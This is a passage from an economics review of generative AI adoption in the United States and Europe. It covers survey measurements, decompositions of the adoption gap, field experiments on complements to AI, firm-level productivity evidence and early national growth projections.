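Hardly anyone measured management, IT and reorganisation together while computers were spreading in the 1990s, so economists have had to reconstruct what happened from data collected for other purposes. With AI, they began collecting data earlier in the technology's spread. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 several teams were asking workers and firms in many countries whether they used it. Price is unlikely to explain the differences they found, because in early 2026 ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version was free.

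### Asking workers and asking firms

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands in May and June 2025 and again in January and February 2026. They collected about 55,000 responses. Each respondent read a short definition of generative AI and answered yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The wording copies a question that the American government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003.

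A commercial company recruited the respondents online, and people who join online panels may be more willing than others to try new software. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. They also compared their American ChatGPT figures with those from a survey that picks households at random by address, and the two agreed closely. If the remaining bias is similar in all seven countries, it raises every national rate but leaves the gaps between them roughly right.

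The data on firms come from two official surveys. In early 2025 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked 157,000 firms with at least ten employees whether they used any of eight listed AI technologies, including older kinds such as image recognition, and for what. The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million employers of all sizes in rotation. Until November 2025 it asked only whether the business had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, so AI use in production is the only measure available for both the EU and the United States.

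### The American lead and the spread within Europe

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. American workers spent 5.2% of all their working hours using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

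In early 2025, 7% of US firms and 4% of EU firms used AI in production. Sweden (9%) and Austria were ahead of the United States. Across the EU, 20% of firms used AI for any purpose, including marketing and accounting. The share was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden and below 10% in Greece, Poland, Romania and a few other countries. Countries rank similarly in surveys of workers and of firms, so either ranking is less likely to be an accident of one questionnaire.

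The average rate of AI use for any purpose in the EU was about 8% in both 2021 and 2023, then rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Countries that started ahead usually gained more percentage points, and the standard deviation of national rates grew from 4.9 to 10.0 points between 2021 and 2025. Bick and colleagues describe this as widening, which is correct in percentage points. But the average grew to about two and a half times its 2021 level while the standard deviation only doubled, so countries with low rates did not fall further behind in proportion.

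Among workers, the American rate rose by 3.6 points between the two rounds, and the German, French and Italian rates rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. With 3,000 to 5,000 respondents per country in each round, a rise of one point is within the sampling error, but the American rise is probably real.

### How much the mix of workers and firms explains

In all seven countries the same kinds of people used AI more. Graduates' usage rate was 25 points higher than other workers', workers up to 45 were 14 points ahead of older ones, and men were only 4 points ahead of women. In the United States, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees used AI, against 26% in those with fewer than ten. In the smallest establishments Americans were no more likely than Europeans to use AI, so the American lead comes from the larger ones. Use by companies also rises with size. In August 2026, 38.8% of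 the largest American companies used AI and 20.8% of the smallest did, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Use Is Surging At Big Companies While Smaller Businesses Hold Back* (2026).

A country with more graduates, software companies and large employers should therefore have a higher rate even if each type of worker behaves the same everywhere. Bick and colleagues measured this with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard method that economists first used to study wage gaps:

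country's rate − US rate = (country's mix − US mix) × US rates by group + country's mix × (country's rates by group − US rates by group)

The first term is the part of the gap that comes from the mix of workers and firms. The second is everything else. (The paper prints the second term with the American mix, in which case the two parts do not quite add up to the gap.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of American workers are graduates, and that 60% of graduates and 30% of other workers use AI. The overall American rate is then 42%. In a European country, 30% of workers are graduates, and 50% of graduates and 25% of other workers use AI, so the overall rate is 32.5%, or 9.5 points lower. The smaller share of graduates accounts for 0.10 × 30 = 3 points of the gap, and the lower rates within each group account for the other 6.5. Using the European difference of 25 points between graduates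 and other workers, instead of the American 30, would make the first part 2.5 points, so the split depends somewhat on which country's rates one uses.

The real average gap was 10.9 points, using both rounds and leaving out the self-employed. The mix of workers and firms accounted for 6.1 points, or about 55%. Two thirds of that came from industry, occupation and firm size, and one third from education, age and sex. The mix explained all of Sweden's gap with the United States but none of Britain's, because Britain would have had an even lower rate with an American mix. Blandin later put the share lower, at between a third and a half, in the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), recorded two weeks after the paper's May revision.

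Europe's small number of large software companies may itself be a result of the problems that held it back with IT. Bartelsman and colleagues argued that strict dismissal laws shrink risky industries, and Schivardi and Schmitz argued that poor management keeps firms small.

### Encouragement from employers

In the second round, Bick and colleagues also asked employees whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, trained them in it or provided the tools. According to their conference slides, 48% of American workers were encouraged to use AI, against 24% in France and Italy. About 42% of American workers had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

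Encouragement predicted use better than anything else. Among employees who had neither tools nor training, 47% of those with encouragement used AI, compared with 10% of those without it. Among employees who had only tools, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once encouragement and tools were accounted for, which weakens the case for government plans to close the gap with courses.

When Bick and colleagues added encouragement to the decomposition, the factors together accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap, and the mix of workers and firms accounted for 55%. These shares add up to 135%, so they evidently overlap. Large firms and software firms encourage AI use more often than small shops do. An American in a large software firm therefore adds to the American lead through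 firm size, industry and encouragement, and each factor's share includes that contribution when the factor is considered alone. There is no single correct way to divide the overlap among the factors, just as there was none for management and dismissal law.

A larger difficulty is that employers may start to encourage AI use only after workers have taken it up. Mert Demirer, an MIT economist who commented on the paper at Brookings, contrasts two ways a technology can enter a firm. Managers can buy it and roll it out, as they did with electric motors. Or workers can find it, show it to colleagues and use it until a manager notices and either approves or forbids it. Personal computers often came in the second way. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, quotes a 1983 magazine report of employees who smuggled them into offices and claimed them as "paperweights and office supplies".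 He also cites a survey in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work.

If AI mostly spreads this way, employers encourage it where many of their staff already use it, and the decomposition attributes to employers an effect that came from their workers. Workers who use AI may also be more likely to notice and remember encouragement. Private use, over which employers have little influence, also suggests that the decomposition overstates their role. Outside their jobs, 61% of American workers used generative AI, against 43% to 55% of European workers. But the American lead is proportionally larger at work, so employers may matter too.

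Even if encouragement does cause use, we still need to know why European employers offer less of it. Sadun, one of the three economists behind "Americans Do IT Better", asks in *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (2026) whether they are adapting sensibly to their circumstances or making a mistake. A firm that cannot easily move staff to new tasks gains less from AI and has less reason to promote it, much as the low-scoring firm in the production function was right to buy fewer computers. If European firms are in that position, a campaign to make their managers more enthusiastic would raise the adoption rate but do little for output.

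Sadun also suspects that generative AI depends on organisation even more than earlier IT did. Firms don't know in advance which tasks it will help with, so they have to let employees experiment, and they may then have to take authority away from experts who will resist. Family firms are less likely to delegate, which would be another reason to expect trouble in Italy.

Regulation can also affect AI use through employers' decisions. A legal department that is unsure about the rules is unlikely to encourage staff to paste documents into a chatbot. So regulation could still be a cause, even though encouragement statistically accounts for nearly the whole gap. Demirer cites his own research with colleagues, which found that European firms' use of IT fell 20% relative to American firms after the EU's data protection regulation took effect. He also notes that companies have released most AI features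 later in Europe. He thinks attitudes are an unlikely explanation, because trust in AI is low on both sides of the Atlantic.

### The link with management scores

Bick and colleagues compared manufacturers' scores in the World Management Survey with the share of firms using AI in production and found a correlation of 0.83 across nine countries. The scores date from 2013 and 2014, so generative AI cannot have raised them. Nine countries is a very small sample, though, and rich countries tend to do well on both measures.

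Data from within one country are more convincing. In an official British survey of 2023, 2% of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20% in the top tenth. Better-managed firms were still more likely to use AI after the statisticians allowed for size, age, industry and region.

In the seven countries, Bick and colleagues asked employees whether their workplace rewarded good performance, promoted on merit and dealt with poor performers. These questions resemble the ones about people management that mattered in the earlier research on IT. Employees who rated their firm one standard deviation higher were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The management score had no further effect once the equation included encouragement, tools and training. Bick and colleagues infer that well-managed firms promote AI directly, rather than just offering bonuses and waiting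 for workers to discover it. However, the same employee answered all the questions, and someone who likes their employer may answer them all favourably.

*Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), by the same five economists, suggests that if management turns out to be a cause of the adoption gap, closing that gap may first require closing the management gap. This suggestion goes a step beyond the data.

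### Hours saved

Bick and colleagues asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. On average, users spent 3.2 hours a week with AI and saved 1.9, which is broadly in line with trials that gave AI tools to randomly chosen workers. Averaged over all workers, counting non-users as saving nothing, the saving was 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in the six European countries. Among those six, the saving was smallest in France (1.0%) and largest in Britain (1.8%).

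Most of the difference in time saved comes from how many people use AI. Savings per user ranged only from 4.8% to 6.1% of hours across the seven countries. Gordon and Sayed found a different pattern for IT, where Europe's weaker response to the technology reduced its growth more than its smaller quantity of computers did. Perhaps a chatbot is nearly as useful to a clerk in Milan as to one in Ohio, and Europe mainly needs more people to use it. But the survey question covers only time saved on existing work, so it would miss the gains from redesigning the work, which is how American firms pulled ahead with computers.

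Saved hours also may not raise output, because a worker who finishes a report early may go home instead of starting another. And the estimates rely on people's guesses about how their week would have gone without AI.

### Productivity by industry

Bick and colleagues compared industries in 29 European countries to see whether AI already affects national statistics. They tested whether industries where many firms used AI in 2025 had grown faster in output per worker than expected from their country's average and from the same industry elsewhere in Europe. They first ran a placebo test on 2015–19, before generative AI existed, because a link in those years would have meant that AI users were the industries that always grew quickly. The table shows how many extra percentage points of annual growth went with a rate of AI use ten percentage points higher. The p-value is the probability of a link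 at least that strong if there were really none.

| Period | All industries | Without utilities | Without utilities and extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 (placebo) | 0.25 (p = 0.48) | 0.10 (p = 0.81) | 0.22 (p = 0.58) |
| 2019–24 | 1.00 (p = 0.03) | 0.48 (p = 0.26) | 0.57 (p = 0.13) |
| 2022–24 | 2.59 (p = 0.01) | 1.46 (p = 0.01) | 1.24 (p = 0.002) |

The placebo test showed no link, as expected, and the link is strong after 2022. Over the two years to 2024, AI use that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 2.2 to 5.2 percentage points more growth, depending on which observations were excluded. The results for 2019–24 are weaker and disappear when utilities, whose output figures are very volatile, are excluded.

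For the United States, Bick and colleagues compared each industry's growth with its own trend before the pandemic. Between late 2022 and autumn 2025, industries where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher had 2.9 points more growth relative to that trend. They stress that this resembles the European result. The resemblance may be partly luck, because the European figure is based on the share of firms using AI rather than the share of workers, so a ten-point difference doesn't mean the same thing in both.

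Timing is a more serious weakness. The measure of AI use comes from early 2025, after the European growth it is supposed to explain. Only about 8% of EU firms used AI in 2023, so much of the adoption happened in the last year of the period or later. Industries that were doing well may have adopted AI because they had the money to try it. The placebo test can't exclude this, because it covers only the years before the pandemic and so misses later shocks, such as the jump in energy prices. A similar test on employment found a significant link in 2015–19, when there should have been none, though it disappeared when extreme cases were removed. After 2019, there was no clear link between AI and employment in either region.

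Applying the American estimate to the 11-point gap between American and European workers implies that AI added 3.2 points to American productivity relative to Europe's after 2022. The hours that workers say they saved imply only 0.9 points. Either the industry figures include growth that has other causes, or AI brings large gains that users don't notice as saved time, which seems early when most firms have not reorganised around it. The smaller number looks safer. Bick himself warned in the Brookings podcast that comparisons between industries do not carry over cleanly to the whole economy.

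### Why other surveys give other numbers

Small changes in a question can change the measured rate by a factor of two or more. In the winter of 2023–24 the Census Bureau replaced its single question with a list of 18 AI technologies and asked about use over six months rather than two weeks. It found that 8.8% of firms used AI, against 5.0% with the usual question at the same time. When the Bureau widened the question in November 2025 from production to any business function, 17% of firms reported using AI.

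That last figure undermines the claim that American firms lead, since Eurostat's broad measure had given 20% for the EU several months earlier. Bick and colleagues believe the Census question misses a lot of use, because it doesn't list technologies and the person answering may not know. They used the European ratio between AI use in production and any AI use to predict what Eurostat's questionnaire would have found in the United States. They got 34%, or 30% for firms with at least ten employees. Their guess is reasonable, but it assumes that American firms spread AI across their departments as European ones do.

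Official US figures remain well below the prediction. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a Census Bureau estimate that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025.

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found much higher rates, with 78% of firms using AI in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Eurostat's figure for Germany was 26%. The questions about the firm were similar, so something else must explain the difference. Bick and colleagues point out that large firms seem to be overrepresented, at least in the American sample, where 30% have 100 or more employees, compared with about 2% of all American firms. The answers are also weighted by number of employees, and without that weighting the American figure drops to 69%. The survey also asked executives about their own use of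 AI before asking about the firm's, which may have led some to answer the second question for themselves.

The order of questions affects workers' answers too. In an experiment with American respondents, Bick and colleagues first asked half whether they had heard of generative AI. That half reported lower use, perhaps because some people guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. The researchers adjusted their 2025 figures for this effect, so the growth between the two rounds depends slightly on that adjustment.

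How often someone must use AI to count as a user affects the rate as much as the wording of the question does. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of American employees used AI in their jobs in Gallup's poll for the second quarter of 2026, a figure that includes people who use it only a few times a year. Only 30% used it a few times a week or more, and 15% used it every day.

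Microsoft's figures rank countries differently from the worker surveys, which put the United States at the top and France near the bottom. Its report on the second quarter of 2026 covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The United States came 21st, with 33.0% of working-age people using generative AI, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026). The share was at least 70% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore, and close to 50% in Ireland, France and Norway.

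Part of the explanation is that Microsoft counts everyone of working age, including students and people without jobs, and estimates use from data on its own products instead of asking people. But Bick and colleagues' survey also found American workers ahead of French ones in private use. And the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026, nearly twice Microsoft's figure. For use at work in France, the surveys seem more reliable, because Eurostat's separate household survey came within four points of Bick and colleagues' rate. Microsoft's ranking is still a reason not to assume that the United States leads in every kind of use.

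Side by side, the measures form a rough pattern:

| What counts as use | United States | Europe | American rate relative to Europe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use by working-age people (Microsoft's estimate) | 33% | nearly 50% in France | 0.7 |
| Any AI in the firm, according to executives | 78% | 65% in Germany, 71% in Britain | 1.1–1.2 |
| Generative AI outside work, employed people | 61% | 43–55% | 1.1–1.4 |
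| Generative AI for one's job | 43% | 26–36% | 1.2–1.7 |
| AI in producing goods or services, firms | 7% | 4% | about 1.8 |
| Share of working hours spent using AI | 5.2% | 1.5–2.8% | 1.9–3.5 |

The American lead is larger on the more demanding measures. If productivity depends on how intensively people use AI at work, the comparison of 43% with 32% understates the gap. Sadun thinks the next task for measurement is to define adoption in terms of productivity. The most common use in Bick and colleagues' survey was writing emails and other communications, which 55% of users did. Nobody yet knows how much an hour of that adds to output.

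### Poorer countries

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is much wider than the gap between the United States and Europe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI in many lower-income economies. Microsoft put average use in the second quarter of 2026 at 28.8% in the richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South", a wider gap than in the previous quarter.

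Bick and colleagues also found that within Europe, a larger share of firms used AI in richer countries. Rich countries adopted most earlier technologies first too, and poorer ones followed. In the podcast, Bick said he expected the countries now behind to catch up eventually, if history is a guide, although for now the leaders are adding users faster.

However, a small rich state can top the ranking of AI use per head and still account for a tiny part of the world's total. A third of working-age Americans is around 70 million people, several times the working-age population of the United Arab Emirates and Singapore combined.

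## Experiments and firm records on what AI needs in order to pay

Surveys show who uses AI, but a firm can use a technology heavily and still gain little, as Spanish firms seem to have done with IT. The question is whether AI also has a positive σ in the earlier production function, so that it does more for firms that manage well or reorganise around it. Some economists have tested this by giving AI, or advice about using it, to randomly chosen people and firms. Others have used official records to track how firms and workers fared after taking up AI.

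### Gains on single tasks

Bick and colleagues reviewed eight studies of workers who used AI for particular tasks. Gains averaged 31%, ranging from 5% for taxi drivers with an AI route planner to 96% for radiologists with a diagnostic tool. Customer support agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and software developers at three large companies completed 26% more tasks. Two studies with very large gains raised the average, and the median was 20%. For an experiment on professional writing, Bick and colleagues used the 18% improvement in quality, although they meant to exclude quality. Participants also finished 40% faster, and using that figure instead would raise the average to about 34%. Most of the studies tested tools that are now several generations old, so the same tasks would probably show larger gains today.

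In all but the radiology study, less experienced or less skilled workers tended to gain most. If the same held for whole firms, AI would help laggards catch up. But the researchers had already chosen the tasks, so the participants didn't have to work out where AI would be useful, as an ordinary firm must. This matters because when management consultants used the model GPT-4, their work improved on tasks within its abilities and got worse on tasks outside them.

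A task experiment also leaves out the rest of the firm's work. Suppose a report takes four hours to draft and six to check, correct and approve. If AI halves the drafting time, output per hour of drafting doubles, but the whole report takes eight hours instead of ten, so overall output per hour rises by only 25%. If the AI's draft needs two extra hours of checking, the gain disappears. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Mert Demirer and others in which large gains on tasks led to much smaller gains in final output, because later steps that people still did held the work up.

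Even on a single task, AI can disrupt a good worker's routine. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in after-sales service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where agents handle several customer chats at once. The assistant could narrow the gap between strong and weak agents. But when the best agents used it, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, and more of their customers got in touch again within ten minutes.

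### Advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Running a business involves deciding which tasks to do. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a business adviser that ran on GPT-4, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that the effect differed with how well a business had been doing before the experiment. The adviser lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing badly by nearly 10%, and may have raised that of businesses that had been doing well by more than 15%. Entrepreneurs in the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice,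 but they chose to act on different parts of it.

This is close to the reverse of what the task experiments found. Suppose the AI adviser tells a café owner to cut prices, advertise more or buy a generator. Each suggestion is reasonable for some café, but the owner has to know which one suits this café. If this explains the result, the complement to the AI was the owner's judgement, which is hard to buy.

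The difference between the groups is better established than the 10% and 15% figures, which come from splitting the sample. The researchers assigned the adviser at random, but not the owners' ability. Successful owners may have had more cash to act on good advice, for example, in which case the complement would have been money rather than ability. A newer model might also warn owners against suggestions that don't suit them.

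### Showing start-ups how others reorganised

A 2026 experiment instead gave AI to every firm and varied what they knew about reorganising around it. *Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, studied 515 young, fast-growing companies in a start-up programme run by the business school INSEAD. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading models, credits to pay for using them and technical training. The researchers randomly assigned the companies either to ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship or to case studies of companies that had rebuilt their work around AI.

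In one case Buteau describes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a company had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers, instead of speeding up one or two. In another, a single product manager could release new features without an engineering team. The workshops took an hour a week, and the experiment ran for ten weeks.

The group that studied these cases found 2.7 (44%) more uses for AI than the other group. Most of the extra uses were in product development and strategy, and the two groups used AI about equally for writing and research. The firms in the first group completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also planned to raise 39.5% less outside capital, although their demand for labour did not change. If that result holds more widely, Europe's shortage of venture capital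 will matter less for new firms of this kind.

Buteau also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This restates the main result, since 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is roughly 1.9, and is not separate evidence. It assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by helping firms find more uses for AI.

The 1.9 is also less impressive than it looks, because only about a third of the companies had any revenue at the start and many were growing from almost nothing. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, so a typical company probably gained much less.

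The experiment also doesn't quite measure σ. It would need to include companies without AI, to check that the workshops didn't simply make founders more ambitious. Still, a case study about automating payments with AI is of little use to a company without AI, so complementarity is the natural interpretation.

Ten hours of case studies were enough to complement AI, probably because start-ups have few old practices to undo. Buteau doubts the same workshops would work as well at a large established company.

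### Older factories and the J-curve

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied manufacturers that did have old practices to undo. They worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread. By 2021, about 23% of factories used some AI for tasks such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting.

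McElheran and colleagues estimated AI's effect on factory productivity in three ways, and all three showed an initial loss. Total factor productivity was 1.33% lower in factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for size, equipment, management and other technology. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of about 2%. The third method gave a loss of 44%. It used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise had held their factory back, and assumed that this expertise affected productivity only through AI. The 44% estimate applies to the roughly 3% of factories that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, and it implies a loss of $11 million a year, about the whole profit of an average factory in the sample. McElheran and colleagues do not treat it as typical, and the smaller estimates are more believable.

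In the original J-curve theory, much of the initial dip is measurement error, but McElheran and colleagues argue that these factories really did produce less. Factories that used more AI accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of a costly adjustment.

There is some evidence of the later rise. Firms that used more AI in 2017 had grown faster by 2021 in sales, employment and output per hour. But the comparison includes only firms that survived, so it leaves out any that AI helped put out of business. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains began to outweigh the losses.

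Most of the loss occurred in factories at least 25 years old. As these factories adopted AI, they dropped management practices that had helped them, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure those workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these practices explains about half of the older factories' loss (32% out of 68%). Percentage losses this large don't simply add up, and on the logarithmic scale of the underlying estimates the share is closer to a third.

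Factories that closely monitored production and targets used more AI, but those with strong people management used less, which conflicts with the earlier evidence on IT and generative AI. A possible reason is that workers decide individually how to use a chatbot, whereas a factory installs an AI inspection system centrally. If so, the American lead in people management may not help with every kind of AI.

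In companies with several factories, those that used no AI were more productive if other factories in the same company used it, although this estimate comes from the less reliable third method. This suggests that a large company can apply what it learns in one factory to its others, which would favour economies with many large companies.

### Records from Denmark and the rest of Europe

Danish employers can hire and dismiss staff about as cheaply as American ones, and Danish workers took up chatbots at a similar rate. If labour law were the main obstacle to gains from AI in Europe, Denmark should be one of the first places where those gains appear. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots were likely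 to have early effects, including software developers, accountants and office clerks.

Workers used chatbots much more where employers supported it. Where employers gave no support, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one every day. Where employers encouraged use and provided tools and training, 93% had used one, 28% used one every day, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Chatbot users in workplaces with such initiatives were also about twice as likely to have taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output.

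But pay and hours hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2% on either earnings or hours. They found the same for daily users and for workplaces that combined encouragement, tools and training. The clearest effect was that chatbot users were more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

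These records cannot show whether the workplaces became more productive, because the company revenue data ended in 2022. Employers may have kept the gains, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of firms that employ both people and AI, cites an earlier finding by Humlum and Vestergaard that only 3% to 7% of the time saved translated into higher pay. Humlum and Vestergaard see the pattern as the low point of a J-curve, but after two years it would look the same if the benefits were small and never grew.

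Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, linked surveys to the accounts of more than 12,000 companies in the EU and the United States between 2019 and 2024. Companies that used AI produced roughly a fifth more per worker, but successful companies are also more likely to buy AI. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of already being successful, the researchers matched each European company with similar American ones and used the American companies' adoption rate to predict the European company's.

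By this method, AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment. The gain came mostly in medium and large companies, and was larger in those that also invested in software and data or in training. This is the best support in European company data for the idea that AI needs complementary investment, but it has two weaknesses. The survey asked about "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" together, so some companies counted as using AI may have had little that we would now call AI. If demand for an industry's products rose in both the United States and Europe, companies in both places could have become more productive and bought AI at the same time, and the method would attribute the whole gain to AI.

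*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in companies, lists other European studies that found gains. They link AI use to higher productivity in German firms in 2018, and report higher productivity in 15 EU countries among firms that had patented AI inventions. These studies mostly treat all AI as one technology, so they cannot show which uses raised productivity.

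In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. That is low, given that even a small effect counted. But profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, because a company that cuts costs at the same time as its competitors may have to pass the savings on to customers.

### Whether agents replace the complements

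Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots or older prediction software rather than agents, which are AI systems that can open files, use other programs and carry out jobs with many steps on their own. Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, studied the company's agent, Codex. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Among people with personal accounts, the share who gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

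Agents could help lagging firms by supplying the skills they lack. A family-owned Italian retailer with no IT staff might ask an agent to write stock-control software, connect it to the tills and draft the new ordering routine. This would remove much of the cost that kept such firms from using IT well. *Organizing Intelligence* models AI that can coordinate work as well as do it. In the model, firms suddenly grow much larger once AI coordinates well enough, then shrink as AI improves further, because they need fewer workers, human or AI, to meet demand. With such AI, a firm could buy good coordination, at least in part.

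New firms already seem to use generative AI in place of some people. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) studied 12.8 million new firm registrations in China. After ChatGPT's release, more firms opened in places that already had more AI innovation, and the whole increase came from small firms and first-time founders. The new founders had less experience and fewer partners. But the effect was concentrated in regions with more AI-related skills, so AI replaced a business partner mainly where skilled people were already common.

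*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that more people started businesses alone, but that most of the top new businesses still came from teams. *AI-Native Firms* compared American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI start-ups had 25% fewer staff, but investors valued them about as highly. Their share of managers was about 15% lower and their share of engineers 13% higher, so they needed less management but more technical skill.

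The other possibility is that agents do most for firms that are already well organised. Codex is available to many kinds of users, but Johnston and colleagues found that they use it very differently:

| Codex and ChatGPT users | Share who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of all text generated |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Staff of organisations with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
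| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on the model's ability, it would be similar everywhere. They attribute the differences to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, skills, and ways of checking the work. OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, though, because they can use the tool without limit and many of them write software, the work it was first designed for. Many people with personal accounts may have no long jobs to hand over. The amount of text an agent generates is also a poor measure of its value. The figures therefore show that surroundings affect how much people use agents, but they don't show an effect on the return.

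*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) provides a reason why the return might differ as well. Its model treats production as a sequence of steps, in which handing work between AI and people is costly. In an invented example, a job has five steps that each take a person an hour. AI can do the first, third and fifth, but a person must spend 50 minutes briefing it and checking the result each time. The job then takes four and a half hours instead of five. If a better model can also do the second step, the first three become one run with one check, and the job takes two hours and 40 minutes. If it can do all five, the job takes 50 minutes. (This assumes that a long run takes no longer to check than a short one.)

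In such a model, AI may save almost nothing for years and then a great deal at once, so disappointing results from chatbots would not rule out large gains from agents. A firm would also benefit sooner if the steps AI can do were consecutive, but many firms would have to redefine jobs to arrange this. Strict employment law could therefore delay the gains even where the AI was just as good.

Managers must also be willing to delegate work to AI. In a June 2026 study of 199 start-up founders by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, how much work the founders gave to AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on how capable they thought it was (summarised in Buteau, *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*). Managers in family firms, who are less inclined to delegate to employees, may be equally reluctant to delegate to AI agents.

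So far, the evidence that AI can replace missing skills and partners comes mainly from new firms, while most evidence from established firms suggests that they need complementary investment. The Kenyan experiment suggests that to change this, agents would have to tell good plans from bad ones for a particular business. The weaker owners had trouble choosing which advice to follow, so an agent that only carried out their decisions faster would not have helped them, but one that could judge plans might have helped them most.

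## Projections of what AI will add to each economy

An experiment with support agents or start-ups covers a few hundred or a few thousand people for some months, but governments want to know what AI will add to national output over a decade. Economists have two main ways to get from these experiments to a national estimate. Task accounting estimates how much AI saves on each piece of work and adds up the savings. The other method treats AI as a better way of producing software, research, design and other intangible capital, and uses growth accounting to estimate the effect on the rest of the economy. Published estimates range from less than 0.1 to more than 3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and much of the disagreement comes from the numbers used in the formulas.

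### Adding up savings on tasks

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that, in a competitive economy, a small saving in one activity raises total factor productivity by the size of the saving times that activity's share of output. If bookkeeping accounts for 5% and software cuts its cost by a fifth, total factor productivity rises by 1%. Applied to AI, this becomes:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those on which AI pays × cost saving on each

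*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example that roughly follows the OECD's assumptions. It assumes that 30% of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning AI could do them or speed them up a good deal. Firms find AI profitable on 20% of those, and it cuts the cost of the tasks where they use it by 30%. Multiplying the three figures gives a gain of 1.8%, or 0.18 percentage points a year over ten years.

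The lowest well-known estimate is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI will raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. He takes 20% of work, weighted by wages, to be exposed to AI, using ratings of individual tasks by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. He assumes that using AI will be profitable for 23% of that work. From two experiments, on writing and customer support, he estimates a 27% saving in labour costs, which is a 14.4% saving in total costs because labour is only part of them.

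He thinks even that may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. He guesses that at most 73% of exposed tasks are of this kind and that the rest, such as diagnosing a patient, will bring a quarter as much saving, which lowers the total to 0.53%. Before this adjustment, output would grow by between 0.93% and 1.56% over the decade, somewhat more than total factor productivity, because firms would also invest more.

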